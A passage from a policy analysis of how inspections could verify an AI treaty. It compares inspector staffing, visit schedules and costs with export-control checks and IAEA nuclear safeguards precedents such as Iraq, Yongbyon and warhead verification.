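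A host that adapts to the visits is a bigger problem. If it knows the dates, it can delay the last day of a training run until the inspectors have gone, then have the better model until they return. Under four-weekly visits, a host that always did this would raise the share of time the finding is out of date from 19% to about 36%. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recommends short-notice visits at random times, which would remove this advantage. If random visits still averaged one every four weeks, the finding would be out of date about 31% of the time whether or not the host held its models back. Random visits would therefore be worse than fixed dates if the host is honest, but better if it always delays its training.

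How much an outdated finding matters depends on its purpose. A state tracking a rival's progress may not mind being one model behind, because the next record-setting model is often only slightly better. With yearly visits, it could be five or six models behind. To enforce a limit, inspectors mainly need to return before the host can finish a forbidden training run. In the earlier example, the hypothetical hall took 35 days to train the trillion-parameter model, so visits every four weeks would catch such a run in progress. Inspectors who came yearly might find the run in the logs, but by then the host could have been using the model for most of a year.

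### Turning visits into inspectors

If an agreement covers 30 sites and each visit takes ten people five days, one round of visits takes 1,500 person-days. An inspector might spend 100 days a year on site and the rest on travel, training and reports. On these illustrative assumptions, the need for staff grows as follows.

| Visits to each site | Person-days on site a year | Inspectors needed |
|---|---|---|
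| Yearly | 1,500 | 15 |
| Every 13 weeks | 6,000 | 60 |
| Every 4 weeks | 19,500 | 195 |
| Weekly | 78,000 | 780 |

The numbers don't include the people who analyze satellite images, keep the chip balance and visit suspicious buildings. They would also have to repeat most of that work.

More frequent visits need not increase the number of chips that inspectors check in a year, as long as they are looking for a fixed amount of missing computation. Suppose they want to know whether the host has secretly removed chips from the hypothetical hall of 100,000 for use elsewhere. If 1,000 chips are missing all year, checking about 298 random places once gives a 95% chance of noticing. To do the same amount of forbidden computing in four weeks, the host would have to take 13,000 chips, and checking 22 random places would then give the same chance. Thirteen visits a year with 22 checks each come to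 286 checks, slightly fewer than the single large sample.

The interruption to the host's work is also modest. Baker assumes, for a rough estimate, that examining one chip puts 100 chips out of use for a day. At that rate, 298 tests a year would take up 29,800 chip-days, worth about $1.4 million at the earlier assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour. The hall's full capacity would rent for about $1.75 billion a year. Running a one-hour test workload at each of 13 visits would add $2.6 million.

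Checking the models offers no such saving. At every visit, inspectors have to find out what the project has trained since the last one, compare the scores and read the usage records. The full team could go once a year to check the hardware, and three people could go for three days on each of the other 12 visits. That would take 4,740 person-days instead of 19,500, and about 47 inspectors instead of 195. Whether three people could learn enough in three days would depend on the quality of the logs and on how freely staff could talk to them.

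### Hiring people who could do the job

Inspectors of this kind could be expensive, because AI companies want to hire the same people. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that inspectors at the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI earn $500,000 to $3 million. These are round figures, but the gap is so wide that more precise ones would hardly change the problem.

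Employing 195 inspectors at ordinary inspectors' pay would cost about $16 million to $25 million a year. At senior AI engineers' pay, it would cost $98 million to $585 million. An inspectorate wouldn't need senior AI engineers to count racks or test servers. If one in five inspectors were senior AI engineers and the rest earned ordinary inspectors' pay, the total would be roughly $32 million to $137 million a year.

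Governments could afford even the highest of these sums, which is about a fifth of the assumed $3 billion price of the chips in the hypothetical hall. Finding qualified inspectors would be harder than finding the money, because there are few of them and most already work for the companies that would need inspecting. A former OpenAI engineer would be well qualified to inspect a Chinese laboratory, but Chinese officials might reasonably worry about where the engineer would work next.

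Rules against such conflicts make recruitment harder. An agreement might bar inspectors from joining an AI company for two years after they leave, and few engineers would accept that at a tenth of their former pay. Term limits add to the turnover. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that the OPCW already loses expertise because of its seven-year limit. With the same limit, an inspectorate of 195 would have to replace at least 28 people a year. Some turnover makes sense in AI, though, because an engineer who hasn't built models for seven years may no longer recognize how people build them.

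### Staying on site

Weekly five-day visits are close to permanent presence, and letting the inspectors stay would take fewer people. Resident inspectors lose less time to travel and might work 220 days a year on site instead of 100. Keeping ten of them at each of 30 sites every weekday would take about 355 people, compared with 780 for weekly visits. If three at each site were enough, it would take about 106 people, fewer than sending teams of ten every four weeks. These figures are also illustrative.

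Resident inspectors also learn what is normal at the site. Someone who has been there for six months knows whether it is unusual for half the hall to be running one job, which a visitor would have to ask. The host gets no advance notice of inspections either, so it can't tidy up or plan its training around them.

But a resident inspector sees only one site, and the weakest part of the claim is that the project has nothing more advanced elsewhere. A host that expected permanent inspectors at its 30 declared sites would have more reason to put its best work at an undeclared one. Visiting teams can go to a different site when they receive a tip. Residents may also grow friendly with the people they are watching or come to depend on the host for housing and visas, and the host has months to learn their habits. The United States and the Soviet Union each accepted resident inspectors at one missile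 plant, but those inspectors monitored what left the plant, which is much less intrusive than reading a company's messages.

For a claim about models, resident inspectors may be more useful in the companies' offices than in data centers. Staff at headquarters can normally see scores and usage records for the whole company, and 30 data centers might belong to only a handful of projects. The six METR researchers at Anthropic are the nearest existing example. Placing six people at each of ten companies would take 60 inspectors, plus a visiting team for the hardware. However, Anthropic invited METR and can end the arrangement.

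### What the host has to give up

If the host assigns one of its staff to escort each inspector, visits every four weeks take another 19,500 person-days a year. The escorts have to know the site well enough to answer questions and spot a secret before the inspectors do.

Before each visit, the host will want to cover or remove whatever the agreement does not entitle inspectors to see. Longer notice for this also gives it more time to hide a model, but even short notice is enough to do so, because it can move the weights within half an hour. Inspectors could ask for the network records from the notice period, so that a cheating host would at least have to alter those too.

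Who does the inspecting may affect how much they can see. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues studied 99 verification provisions in arms-control agreements from 1959 to 2015. In 58 of the 61 provisions from two-party agreements, the states inspected each other instead of using an international body. Inspectors from international bodies had access to wider areas, while states inspecting each other tended to get a close look at particular items. If an American-Chinese agreement followed this pattern, inspectors would be well placed to check that chips are genuine but poorly placed to find out whether a better model or cluster exists in the next building.

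The same data support using international bodies for challenge inspections. These bodies were responsible for 9 of the 13 challenge provisions Chennery and colleagues counted, but only 21% of all the provisions. Thirteen is a small number, and agreements with many members may simply have needed such a body more. Still, a state may find it easier to admit an international official than a rival's officer to a suspicious building.

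Baker thinks secrecy would be manageable if researchers developed ways to test chips without revealing the data and software on them. He accepts that companies would still worry about having inspectors near sensitive information, but points out that states tolerated this in nuclear arms control. This argument is more persuasive for chips than for models, because an inspector can confirm that a chip is genuine without learning what it computes. To judge whether a model is the company's best, an inspector has to read the company's records, and one who is a good engineer could remember the most valuable parts without taking notes.

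For this reason both sides would want to vet the inspectors. The sending state needs to know that they won't sell what they learn or take bribes from the host, and the host will suspect that some of them are spies. If the host can reject individual inspectors, it can slow inspections by rejecting many of them, starting with those who know most about AI. If it can't reject them, its companies will show the inspectors less. Vetting often takes months even within one government, so an inspectorate would have to start vetting well before the first visit and keep trained replacements ready.

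Test equipment raises similar suspicions. The host fears that a foreign computer connected to its cluster will copy data or plant malicious software, and the inspectors fear that the host has altered the machine overnight. Inspectors could bring several identical machines, let the host pick some to take apart, and then use the others. The host may refuse to let a used machine leave, because it could contain secrets, so the inspectors would need a new one for each visit or a sealed room at the site. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that such equipment doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves visible signs. This standard is easier to meet, but it requires someone to return and check for those signs.

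The two sides would also have to keep rewriting the procedures. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention date from 1997 and still largely work, because chemical weapons have hardly changed. An AI agreement that listed approved tests, chips and log formats would need revision every year or two, and the tests would need it more often. Every revision would reopen the negotiation and give a reluctant host a chance to delay. If each revision took a year to agree while the best models changed every nine weeks, inspectors would usually be working with rules written for systems the project had already replaced.

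Meters built into the chips could replace some visits, but according to estimates Ansari cites, they would take 5.5 to 8 years to develop and deploy, and people would have to make those visits until then.

### Resources for export-control checks

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already sends officers abroad to check on American goods, including AI hardware. In these end-use checks, an officer visits a foreign buyer to see whether the goods are where they should be and are being used properly. The department's December 2025 visit in the Super Micro case was one of these checks.

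An analyst in Washington picks a shipment from trade and licensing records. BIS then notifies the foreign government or the company, and an officer goes to the site, collects evidence and recommends a rating. "Favorable" means the buyer is complying, "unfavorable" means something is wrong, and "unverified" means the officer couldn't complete the check. Buyers with either of the last two ratings should go on a watch list.

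The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Officers stationed abroad did about 88% of them. There were 12 such officers in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), which means an average of about 135 checks each, or one every 1.6 working days. A visit in the staffing example takes 50 person-days. The difference is reasonable, because the officer only has to confirm that certain goods are present and in proper use, but that pace can't leave much time for opening servers. The checks also cover all kinds of controlled goods, not just AI chips.

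In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his testimony to Congress as head of the bureau, Kessler (2026) asked for money to increase the number of enforcement officials overseas from 25 to 65. The 25 may include unfilled posts, since Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove spoke of "only 11" officers at a hearing covered by New Kerala (2026). Even 65 would be a third of the 195 inspectors in the four-weekly example.

Kessler told Congress that the bureau's enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and that his staff had more cases and leads than they could handle. The enforcement unit had $122 million and 299 positions in fiscal 2026, and he requested $301 million and 669 positions for 2027. Most of these people investigate cases inside the United States, so it is hard to estimate the price of a check from the budget. Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027* reports a requested increase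 from $235 million to $450 million for the whole bureau. The House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies* includes an increase for the bureau.

More money has not always solved the staff shortage. GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, found that the bureau's funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, while its positions rose from 403 to 585. It recommended that the Commerce Department plan its workforce further ahead. At the end of that period, a Senate report still found only 11 officers abroad for these checks and too few Chinese speakers and China experts in enforcement, according to Fortune (2024). The bureau's annual report describes a "major ramp-up" in enforcement staff during 2026. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren, its leading Democrat, countered that the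 Commerce Department as a whole had lost roughly 20% of its staff, which could be true even if the bureau's enforcement staff grew.

The most detailed review of checks in China is the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026). In fiscal 2024, the bureau selected 174 of nearly 1.8 million exports to China and Hong Kong for a check after delivery, or about one in 10,000. When an earlier audit reported a similar figure, the bureau objected that most American exports are outside its authority and that many others, such as farm products, pose little risk. The objection is fair, and the bureau may check a much larger share of AI chip exports.

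BIS has less excuse for how it handled the checks after selecting them. Of the 642 it chose for China and Hong Kong between fiscal 2020 and 2024, 99 were still open when the auditors looked, and officers had never carried out 23 of those. Another 38 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases with a bad result, staff had not put the Chinese parties on the watch list. Managers learned of all this from the auditors, partly because the bureau's computer system can't alert anyone to an overdue check. BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations and has begun to act on them. An AI inspectorate would also need clerks and software, and an overdue visit would matter more because the asset to be checked would soon be out of date.

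Access also depends on the host here. When lawmakers at the hearing asked whether China was delaying checks, David Peters, the bureau's head of enforcement, said he had "not yet seen evidence" of long obstruction, though he agreed that a year's delay would be unreasonable. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (May 2026) reports that, of 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus, officers failed to complete 94 and found a problem in 38. Anyone planning inspections should expect some visits to produce no answer and budget for a second attempt.

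The May audit also found that the analysts had no common method for choosing what to check. One analyst looked at shipments from the past 12 months, while another went back five years. None had done a risk assessment, and they searched millions of records mostly by hand.

The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General recommended that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) work out how many high-risk shipments it needs to check. BIS refused, saying that the number depends on the government's priorities and on where officers can get access, and that a target would push officers to rush. The Inspector General's office replied that BIS already sets yearly targets for its checks, and asked it to reconsider.

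## How the effort compares with inspecting a nuclear site

People who want inspections of AI projects often point to the IAEA, whose inspectors have visited nuclear sites since the 1960s. Whether inspecting an AI project looks harder depends on which nuclear task one compares it with. Checking the fuel at a declared power station is routine, but finding a plant that a state has hidden is much harder, and the IAEA has missed some.

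### A routine inspection, step by step

The IAEA's checks, called safeguards, begin with the state's declaration of how much nuclear material it has and where. Each facility also submits an itemized list. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes this list, which gives the material's type, quantity, exact location and form (such as pellets, powder or gas), along with any changes since the last list.

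Inspectors then compare the plant with its drawings. According to NTI, a Washington nonprofit that works on nuclear threats, they check that the design information is correct and complete and that nobody has misused the plant. They start early if they can, because a hidden pipe is easier to spot before builders close the walls. In Finland, they are already checking an unfinished underground store for spent fuel.

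Next, inspectors check the nuclear material. At a power reactor, the fuel comes in large assemblies that they can count. Spent fuel under water gives off a faint blue glow, which a partly autonomous robot can now check for. At a plant that handles powder or liquid, inspectors weigh containers, measure radiation and send small samples to a laboratory. They test a random selection of items, using the same kind of formula as for the hall of chips.

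Inspectors use the measurements to check whether any material is missing. Suppose a fuel factory starts the year with 8,000 kg of uranium, receives 100,000 kg and ships 99,000 kg. It should have 9,000 kg left. If the inspectors find 8,990 kg, 10 kg is unaccounted for. To judge whether that matters, they compare it with the significant quantity, roughly the amount from which a state could make one bomb. The IAEA sets this at 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium. At 4% enrichment, the missing 10 kg contains 0.4 kg of uranium-235, so it is probably a weighing error.

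The balance works less well at a large plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel. If the plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and the measurements are off by 1%, the error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The chip balance has the same difficulty, which better arithmetic does not remove. The IAEA compensates by watching large plutonium plants much more closely.

Seals and cameras monitor nuclear sites between inspectors' visits. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, though it can't prevent them from doing so. In 2023, the IAEA verified 26,000 seals and maintained 1,376 cameras. Its electronic seals, cameras and measuring systems worked more than 99.9% of the time in the year to June 2025, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The agency's offices now receive much of the data remotely,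 and inspectors at seven Canadian facilities use image-recognition software to review camera footage faster.

How often inspectors return depends on how long a state would need to turn a site's nuclear material into a bomb. The IAEA aims to detect a diversion within about a month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium still in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. These periods are based on chemistry and engineering, and they have hardly changed in decades.

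Even this job becomes impossible if the host keeps inspectors out. The IAEA has had no access to Iran's key nuclear facilities since Israel and the United States attacked some of them in June 2025, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Before the attacks, the agency calculated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough uranium-235 for ten significant quantities. In November 2026, it reported that it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use. The IAEA (2026) had warned Iran of this in a January letter, and Iran replied that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally untenable.

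### The size of the job

In 2025, IAEA inspectors carried out nearly 3,000 verifications at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations in 190 states, according to El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news report on the agency's annual statement. The latest exact count of field days is for 2023, when inspectors spent 14,302 days on 3,136 verifications, or about 4.6 days each. The safeguards department has around 870 staff, including a core group of about 275 inspectors who regularly go into the field, according to an issue of the IAEA's bulletin from a few years ago.

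The table compares these figures with the earlier staffing example, in which ten inspectors spend five days at each of 30 AI sites every four weeks.

| | IAEA safeguards | AI inspectorate (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Places covered | over 1,400 | 30 |
| Visits a year | nearly 3,000 | 390 |
| Days in the field a year | 14,302 | 19,500 |
| Days per visit | about 4.6 | 50 |
| Inspectors | about 275 | 195 |

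On these assumptions, inspecting 30 AI sites would take about a third more field days than inspecting all the nuclear sites under safeguards in the world. Most of the difference comes from the size of the team and how often it returns. If the full team comes only once a year and three people make the other visits, the total falls to 4,740 days, a third of the IAEA's. Nuclear inspection effort also varies widely around the average. A small country with hardly any nuclear material needs few visits, while at Rokkasho in Japan the IAEA helps run an on-site laboratory.

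The IAEA's experience suggests that the AI inspectorate in the example would need more staff than estimated. The estimate of 195 inspectors was based on each spending 100 days a year on site. IAEA inspectors average about 52 days a year in the field, and at that rate the AI inspectorate would need 375. The IAEA's safeguards department also employs about two other people, including analysts and technicians, for every field inspector.

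Inspectors also need training. New IAEA inspectors take a six-month introductory course, which 11 people completed in the year to June 2025. The best public AI model has recently changed every nine weeks. At that rate, it would change two or three times during the course if AI inspectors needed one of the same length.

Money is a smaller problem. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) sets aside €171.4 million for nuclear verification in 2026, or 39% of the agency's regular operating budget. That is about €12,000 for each of 14,302 field days, including laboratories, equipment and analysis. At the same rate, the AI inspectorate would cost about €234 million a year with full teams or €57 million with the cheaper plan. AI engineers' pay would raise those figures, but they would still be small compared with the price of the chips.

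Member states may be reluctant to pay even that. They held the IAEA's regular budget for 2026 at the 2025 level, with no allowance for inflation, although the agency says it is safeguarding a record amount of material.

### What makes the AI job harder

Nuclear inspectors have a great advantage because plutonium and uranium emit radiation that instruments can recognize, and handling these materials leaves microscopic particles behind. According to the IAEA, inspectors found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared sites in Iran in 2019 and 2020, even though Iran had tried to clean up the sites. Training a model on a secret cluster leaves no such trace in the room after the cluster is removed.

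A second advantage of nuclear inspection is that the threshold stays fixed. Eight kilograms of plutonium matters as much now as it did in 1980. An agreed limit on AI training would have to fall as methods improved, and a claim about a project's best model has no fixed threshold.

Nuclear inspectors can also check a state's stocks against its records. If the state moves 8 kg of plutonium to a secret workshop, its stores are 8 kg short, and inspectors may find the gap. But if a project copies a model's weights to a secret server, the original stays in place and nothing is missing from the inventory. Checking stocks against records is therefore useful for chips, which leave a gap when they are moved, but close to useless for models.

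Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that AI's dual uses are harder to separate. They point out that the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, while the same computing cluster can train a medical model or one that writes cyberweapons. Nuclear technology is more like AI in this respect, since the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, but an inspector can tell which by measuring how far the plant has enriched the uranium. No comparable measurement exists for an AI model, so inspectors would have to test what it can do and then argue about the result.

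Finally, AI inspectors would have to keep rewriting their procedures, while nuclear inspectors can use much the same ones for decades. The IAEA still bases its main safeguards agreements on a text from the early 1970s. Its instruments improve, but accounting for uranium is much the same job as it was in 1990.

### What makes it easier

AI is easier to inspect than nuclear weapons in some ways, which comparisons between the two tend to understate. Few factories can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors who monitored all of them would be able to track future supply better than the IAEA has ever tracked uranium. Uranium ore occurs in many countries, and several states have built centrifuges in ordinary-looking workshops.

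A hidden AI cluster also needs much more electricity than a hidden centrifuge plant. Enriching enough natural uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 separative work units, the industry's measure of enrichment effort. At an assumed 100 kilowatt-hours per unit, a plant that did this once a year would draw about 57 kilowatts on average, not counting lighting and other services, which is no more than a supermarket might use. The hidden cluster of 6,800 chips considered earlier would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly 100 times as much as the plant.

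Inspectors of an AI site can also use the logs that AI companies already keep, which are usually more complete than a chemical plant's records. Logs are easier to forge than uranium, but a forger has to make them match the power meter readings, the billing records and what the staff remember.

An AI inspector can also check a chip by running it, whereas nobody can check a warhead by setting it off.

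### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors visited its research center at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year. They checked the declared reactor fuel and correctly found it in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly building large electromagnetic machines at Tarmiya and developing centrifuges, both to enrich uranium. Iraq did some of the secret work at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the inspectors did not routinely enter.

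The IAEA had the right to request a special inspection elsewhere, but it had never used this right to look for a secret plant. Foreign intelligence services did not make up for this. Western analysts who knew of the site at Tarmiya had not worked out what it was for, even though its machines needed a very large power supply. Heavy power use therefore helps reveal a secret site only if someone investigates what the power is for.

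Inspectors learned the size of Iraq's nuclear programme only after the country lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council ordered it to open its sites. That June, a team photographed trucks carrying parts of uranium enrichment machines away from a military base while Iraqi guards fired warning shots.

Iraq also exploited the time between visits. After it invaded Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from the reactor fuel that the IAEA was safeguarding. Inspectors came in November and correctly concluded that the fuel was still there, but this gave them little indication of what Iraq meant to do before they returned.

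Baker points out that the safeguards of that period focused on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. All the weapons programmes concerned came to light or ended before they produced a bomb, though in Iraq's case this took a war.

### What the Additional Protocol changed

The IAEA's response was the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement whose standard text dates from 1997. A state that accepts it must declare its nuclear material and much else, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, some research, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors also get complementary access, the right to visit places outside the usual inspection points with 24 hours' notice, or sometimes two. They can wipe surfaces there and have a laboratory check the wipes for particles.

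They use this right sparingly. Only 183 of the 3,011 verifications in 2018 were visits of this kind, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. Analysts do much of the work at a desk, comparing declarations with trade records, scientific papers and satellite images. Governments also pass on tips from their intelligence agencies. In 2018, Israel's prime minister publicly named Turquzabad, one of the three Iranian locations where inspectors later found uranium particles.

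The IAEA decides where to look by listing the routes by which a state could get material for a bomb and estimating how long each would take. It pays closer attention to routes that would take two years or less. It has also asked national experts to describe a hypothetical secret plant and the equipment and skills it would need. An AI inspectorate could likewise list the ways a project might obtain a better model than the one it shows. But the shortest route would be to copy a model file and train it a little further, which takes days or weeks.

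The EU regards the Additional Protocol, together with the older comprehensive safeguards agreement, as the current standard for nuclear verification. The protocol has improved verification, but slowly. In 2025, 182 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements, and 138 of these also had the protocol in force. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of those 138 states. For the other 63, it reached that conclusion only for declared material, because it was still assessing whether they had any undeclared material.

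That broader conclusion is the closest nuclear inspection comes to confirming completeness. Nearly 30 years after the protocol, the IAEA can draw it for about two-fifths of the states with comprehensive agreements. An unfinished assessment is not a sign of cheating, and many of these states have very little nuclear material. But the IAEA takes years to assess completeness, while an AI inspector would have to reassess it every few weeks.

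Neither the United States nor China is among the 75. According to the IAEA, the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, which also include Russia, France and Britain, accept safeguards through voluntary offers, and its conclusions about them cover material in selected facilities. The states that have let inspectors look for undeclared nuclear activity across their whole territory are mostly those that had already given up nuclear weapons. An AI agreement would require the two leading powers to accept a kind of inspection they have never accepted for their own nuclear programmes.

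### The hall at Yongbyon

In November 2010, North Korea showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, more than 1,000 centrifuges in a building at its Yongbyon nuclear complex. No foreigner was known to have seen them before. His hosts said that the plant had 2,000 centrifuges, that they had begun work on it in April 2009 and that it was already making low-enriched uranium for a reactor. The visit was too short for Hecker to confirm that the centrifuges were running.

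The hall was real, but the speed of its construction made analysts suspicious. Foreign monitors had been at Yongbyon until April 2009 and had seen no such plant. Centrifuges spin extremely fast and break easily, and other countries had needed many years to get large numbers of them working. North Korea could hardly have gone from none to 2,000 centrifuges in about 19 months, so analysts inferred that it had developed and tested them somewhere else.

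In this case, experts learned of a hidden site from a genuine one, and AI inspectors could reason the same way. A strong model normally comes after smaller models, failed runs and many experiments. If the host presents a very good model and the host's logs contain none of that earlier work, the inspectors should ask where it took place. They should ask the same question if the engineers run the cluster with suspicious ease.

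But the inference did not reveal the other site's location. In 2018, independent analysts publicly identified a suspected enrichment plant at Kangson, near Pyongyang, but other experts doubted the identification. By 2025, the IAEA's director general was calling Kangson an undeclared enrichment facility. North Korea had also made the inference possible by showing off. A host that wanted to look weak would display something unremarkable, and experts would see nothing in it to suggest another site.

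### Telling a real warhead from a decoy

The nuclear task most like the AI one is confirming that an object is a real warhead without learning how it works. If two states agree to dismantle 100 warheads each, one of them could hand over 100 convincing fakes. Inspectors would like to look inside, but the design is among the host's most valuable secrets.

In a 1967 test, American officials had inspectors follow a mock dismantlement that included both real and fake weapons. Inspectors with more access were better at spotting the fakes, but they also learned more secret information. Much of the research since then has looked for ways to detect fakes without revealing secrets.

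One way to check that a warhead is real is to measure its attributes, a few properties that any warhead of its type should have, such as more than a certain mass of plutonium. The instrument takes a detailed reading, but an information barrier, a box of electronics between the detector and the inspector, shows only a green or red light. The other way is to compare the object with a template, a reading from a warhead that both sides accept as real. This is harder to fool because a fake has to match the whole pattern instead of passing a few thresholds. But the two sides first have to agree on a real warhead, perhaps by letting the inspectors pick one at random from missiles on duty.

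In either case, the inspectors have to trust the box. The host worries that it records secrets, and the inspectors worry that it shows a green light whatever is being inspected. In 2014, researchers at Princeton proposed a way to avoid relying on this trust, based on an idea from cryptography called a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Suppose that sending neutrons through a real warhead would add 600 counts to a detector at a certain spot. The host secretly preloads that detector with 400 counts, so the total should be 1,000. It preloads the detectors at all the other spots so that a real warhead would bring each of them to 1,000 too. The inspectors then see the same total everywhere and learn nothing about the design. If the object is a fake that adds only 550 counts at the first spot, the total there is 950, and the inspectors can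 tell it is a fake.

The host could cheat by loading the detectors to suit the fake. To prevent this, the host has to prepare two identical sets, and the inspectors choose which one goes on the trusted warhead and which on the object under test. A host that has loaded one set differently has to guess their choice, so its chance of escaping detection is one in two in a single round, but less than one in 1,000 over ten rounds.

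The trials so far have been far from routine use. In 1989, American scientists took readings from a Soviet warhead on a cruiser in the Black Sea. The readings showed that detection was possible, but they also included details a state would want to keep secret. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed attribute measurements with information barriers, but never put them into service. In 2009, British and Norwegian teams practised dismantling a mock weapon that contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. The Princeton group later tried its own method on small metal cubes.

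The Star's *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector* reports that researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy used millions of simulated components to train a neural network to tell real warhead components from fakes by their neutron patterns. They put a polythene wall with 400 holes between the object and the detector to obscure the object's shape. They also criticized information barriers as complex and open to hidden back doors, and suggested that both sides write and train the software together and then seal it. The researchers said they could not publish specific data because warhead designs are classified, so outsiders can't easily check how well the method works. According to The Star, they had yet to convince Chinese military leaders that the method was safe or other countries that it was trustworthy.

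AI hardware is easier to verify than a warhead because inspectors can buy the same type of chip to use as a template, and any design they might learn from it belongs to a manufacturer that sells it widely. A project's best AI model is harder to verify. Zero-knowledge methods may well let a host prove that a given set of weights achieved a given score without handing the weights over, but nobody outside the project has a trusted example of its best model to compare with the one on display.

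### Counting missiles and watching a gate

Arms control has mostly avoided the decoy problem by counting large objects and treating each one as real. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Inspectors chose a missile at a base, the host opened its nose with the contents under covers, and the inspectors counted the objects without having to prove that each was a warhead. Every object counts toward the host's limit, so the host has no reason to add fakes. If the host said that an object was not nuclear, inspectors could check it with a neutron detector.

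An AI agreement could use the same approach. If a limit covers chips, inspectors can count every rack as full of working chips unless the host proves otherwise, which shifts the burden of exposing replicas to the host. This does not help when a host wants to look stronger than it is, or when it keeps chips in a building that inspectors never enter.

The AI example also involves 390 visits a year, nearly 22 times as many as the 18 a year for nuclear inspections. Eighteen were enough because missiles, silos and submarines change slowly and satellites could watch them between inspections.

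The precedent has also lapsed. The two countries paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Princeton's programme on science and global security (Princeton SGS, 2026) warns that states could gradually lose the habit of hosting inspectors at sensitive sites. It says people generally regard such inspections as "intrusive, complex, and costly", and plans to demonstrate virtual inspections in 2028.

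The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went further and put inspectors at factory gates. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, thirty Americans lived beside the missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia for 13 years and watched every truck that left to make sure none carried a banned SS-20 missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Americans had to be this careful because Votkinsk still made a permitted missile that partly resembled the banned one.

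That comes to 390 inspector-years for one gate. The monitoring worked because a missile is too big to leave except through the gate, and because the inspectors didn't need to know what went on inside. Guards at the gate of a data center could do something similar for chips, since a server with eight H100s weighs more than 100 kg, but they couldn't catch a model sent out over a network cable.

### How far the precedents support AI inspections

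Baker makes the most careful case that the nuclear record is encouraging. He asks whether states have already coped with problems as bad as the main ones an AI agreement would face. On secrecy, he notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, which was surely as sensitive as the address of a data center. On law and habit, he points out that every strong nuclear verification system grew out of a weaker one. The IAEA covered research reactors before it covered all of a state's nuclear facilities, and the superpowers inspected medium-range missiles before long-range ones.

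He also finds no known major failure in the strongest system of each kind: the IAEA's safeguards with the Additional Protocol, the American-Russian inspection treaties, and the sensor network for nuclear tests. States made only a few known attempts at serious violations under these systems, such as developing a banned missile, and the systems detected them all. However, the record would look just as good if other violations had gone undiscovered.

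Baker roughly calculates that the direct cost of inspecting AI chips would be no more than states accepted for nuclear safeguards. The illustrative figures above are broadly consistent with this, at €57 million to €234 million a year against the IAEA's €171 million. But inspection is only part of the cost, because building verification into chips could make them more expensive to manufacture and slower to use. Baker says that research and narrow rules could "theoretically" keep the overall cost similar to that of nuclear safeguards, so it remains uncertain whether a scheme on the necessary scale would be affordable.

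Baker's conclusion also covers only rules on training with thousands of specialized chips. It depends on those chips containing secure verification mechanisms, which engineers still have to develop, and on ordinary chips not offering a way round the rules. Within those conditions the argument seems sound. But Baker was asking whether states could enforce rules on large training runs. He did not claim that inspectors could certify that a model was a rival's best, and nothing in the nuclear record shows that they could.

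Later work supports parts of the argument. Krawec looked for an AI version of each of 24 IAEA tools. She thinks a hardware inventory for data centers, the counterpart of the nuclear material list, makes sense in principle but would be hard to achieve for now because no existing authority could demand one. That fits Baker's view that missing institutions are a large part of the problem. Krawec's most practical suggestion is a public database of news, papers and shipping data, which needs nobody's permission. The IAEA already runs such a database, updates it twice a day, and has analysts check the entries by hand. An AI version would help inspectors choose where to look, but it would contain little that a host had kept secret.

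Krawec also argues that the IAEA works because it cross-checks what the state reports, what inspectors find, and information from elsewhere. This may be the most useful lesson for AI, where each source is weaker than its nuclear counterpart. An inspector reading a forged log might not detect the forgery, but the log could still contradict a power meter's readings or an engineer's account.

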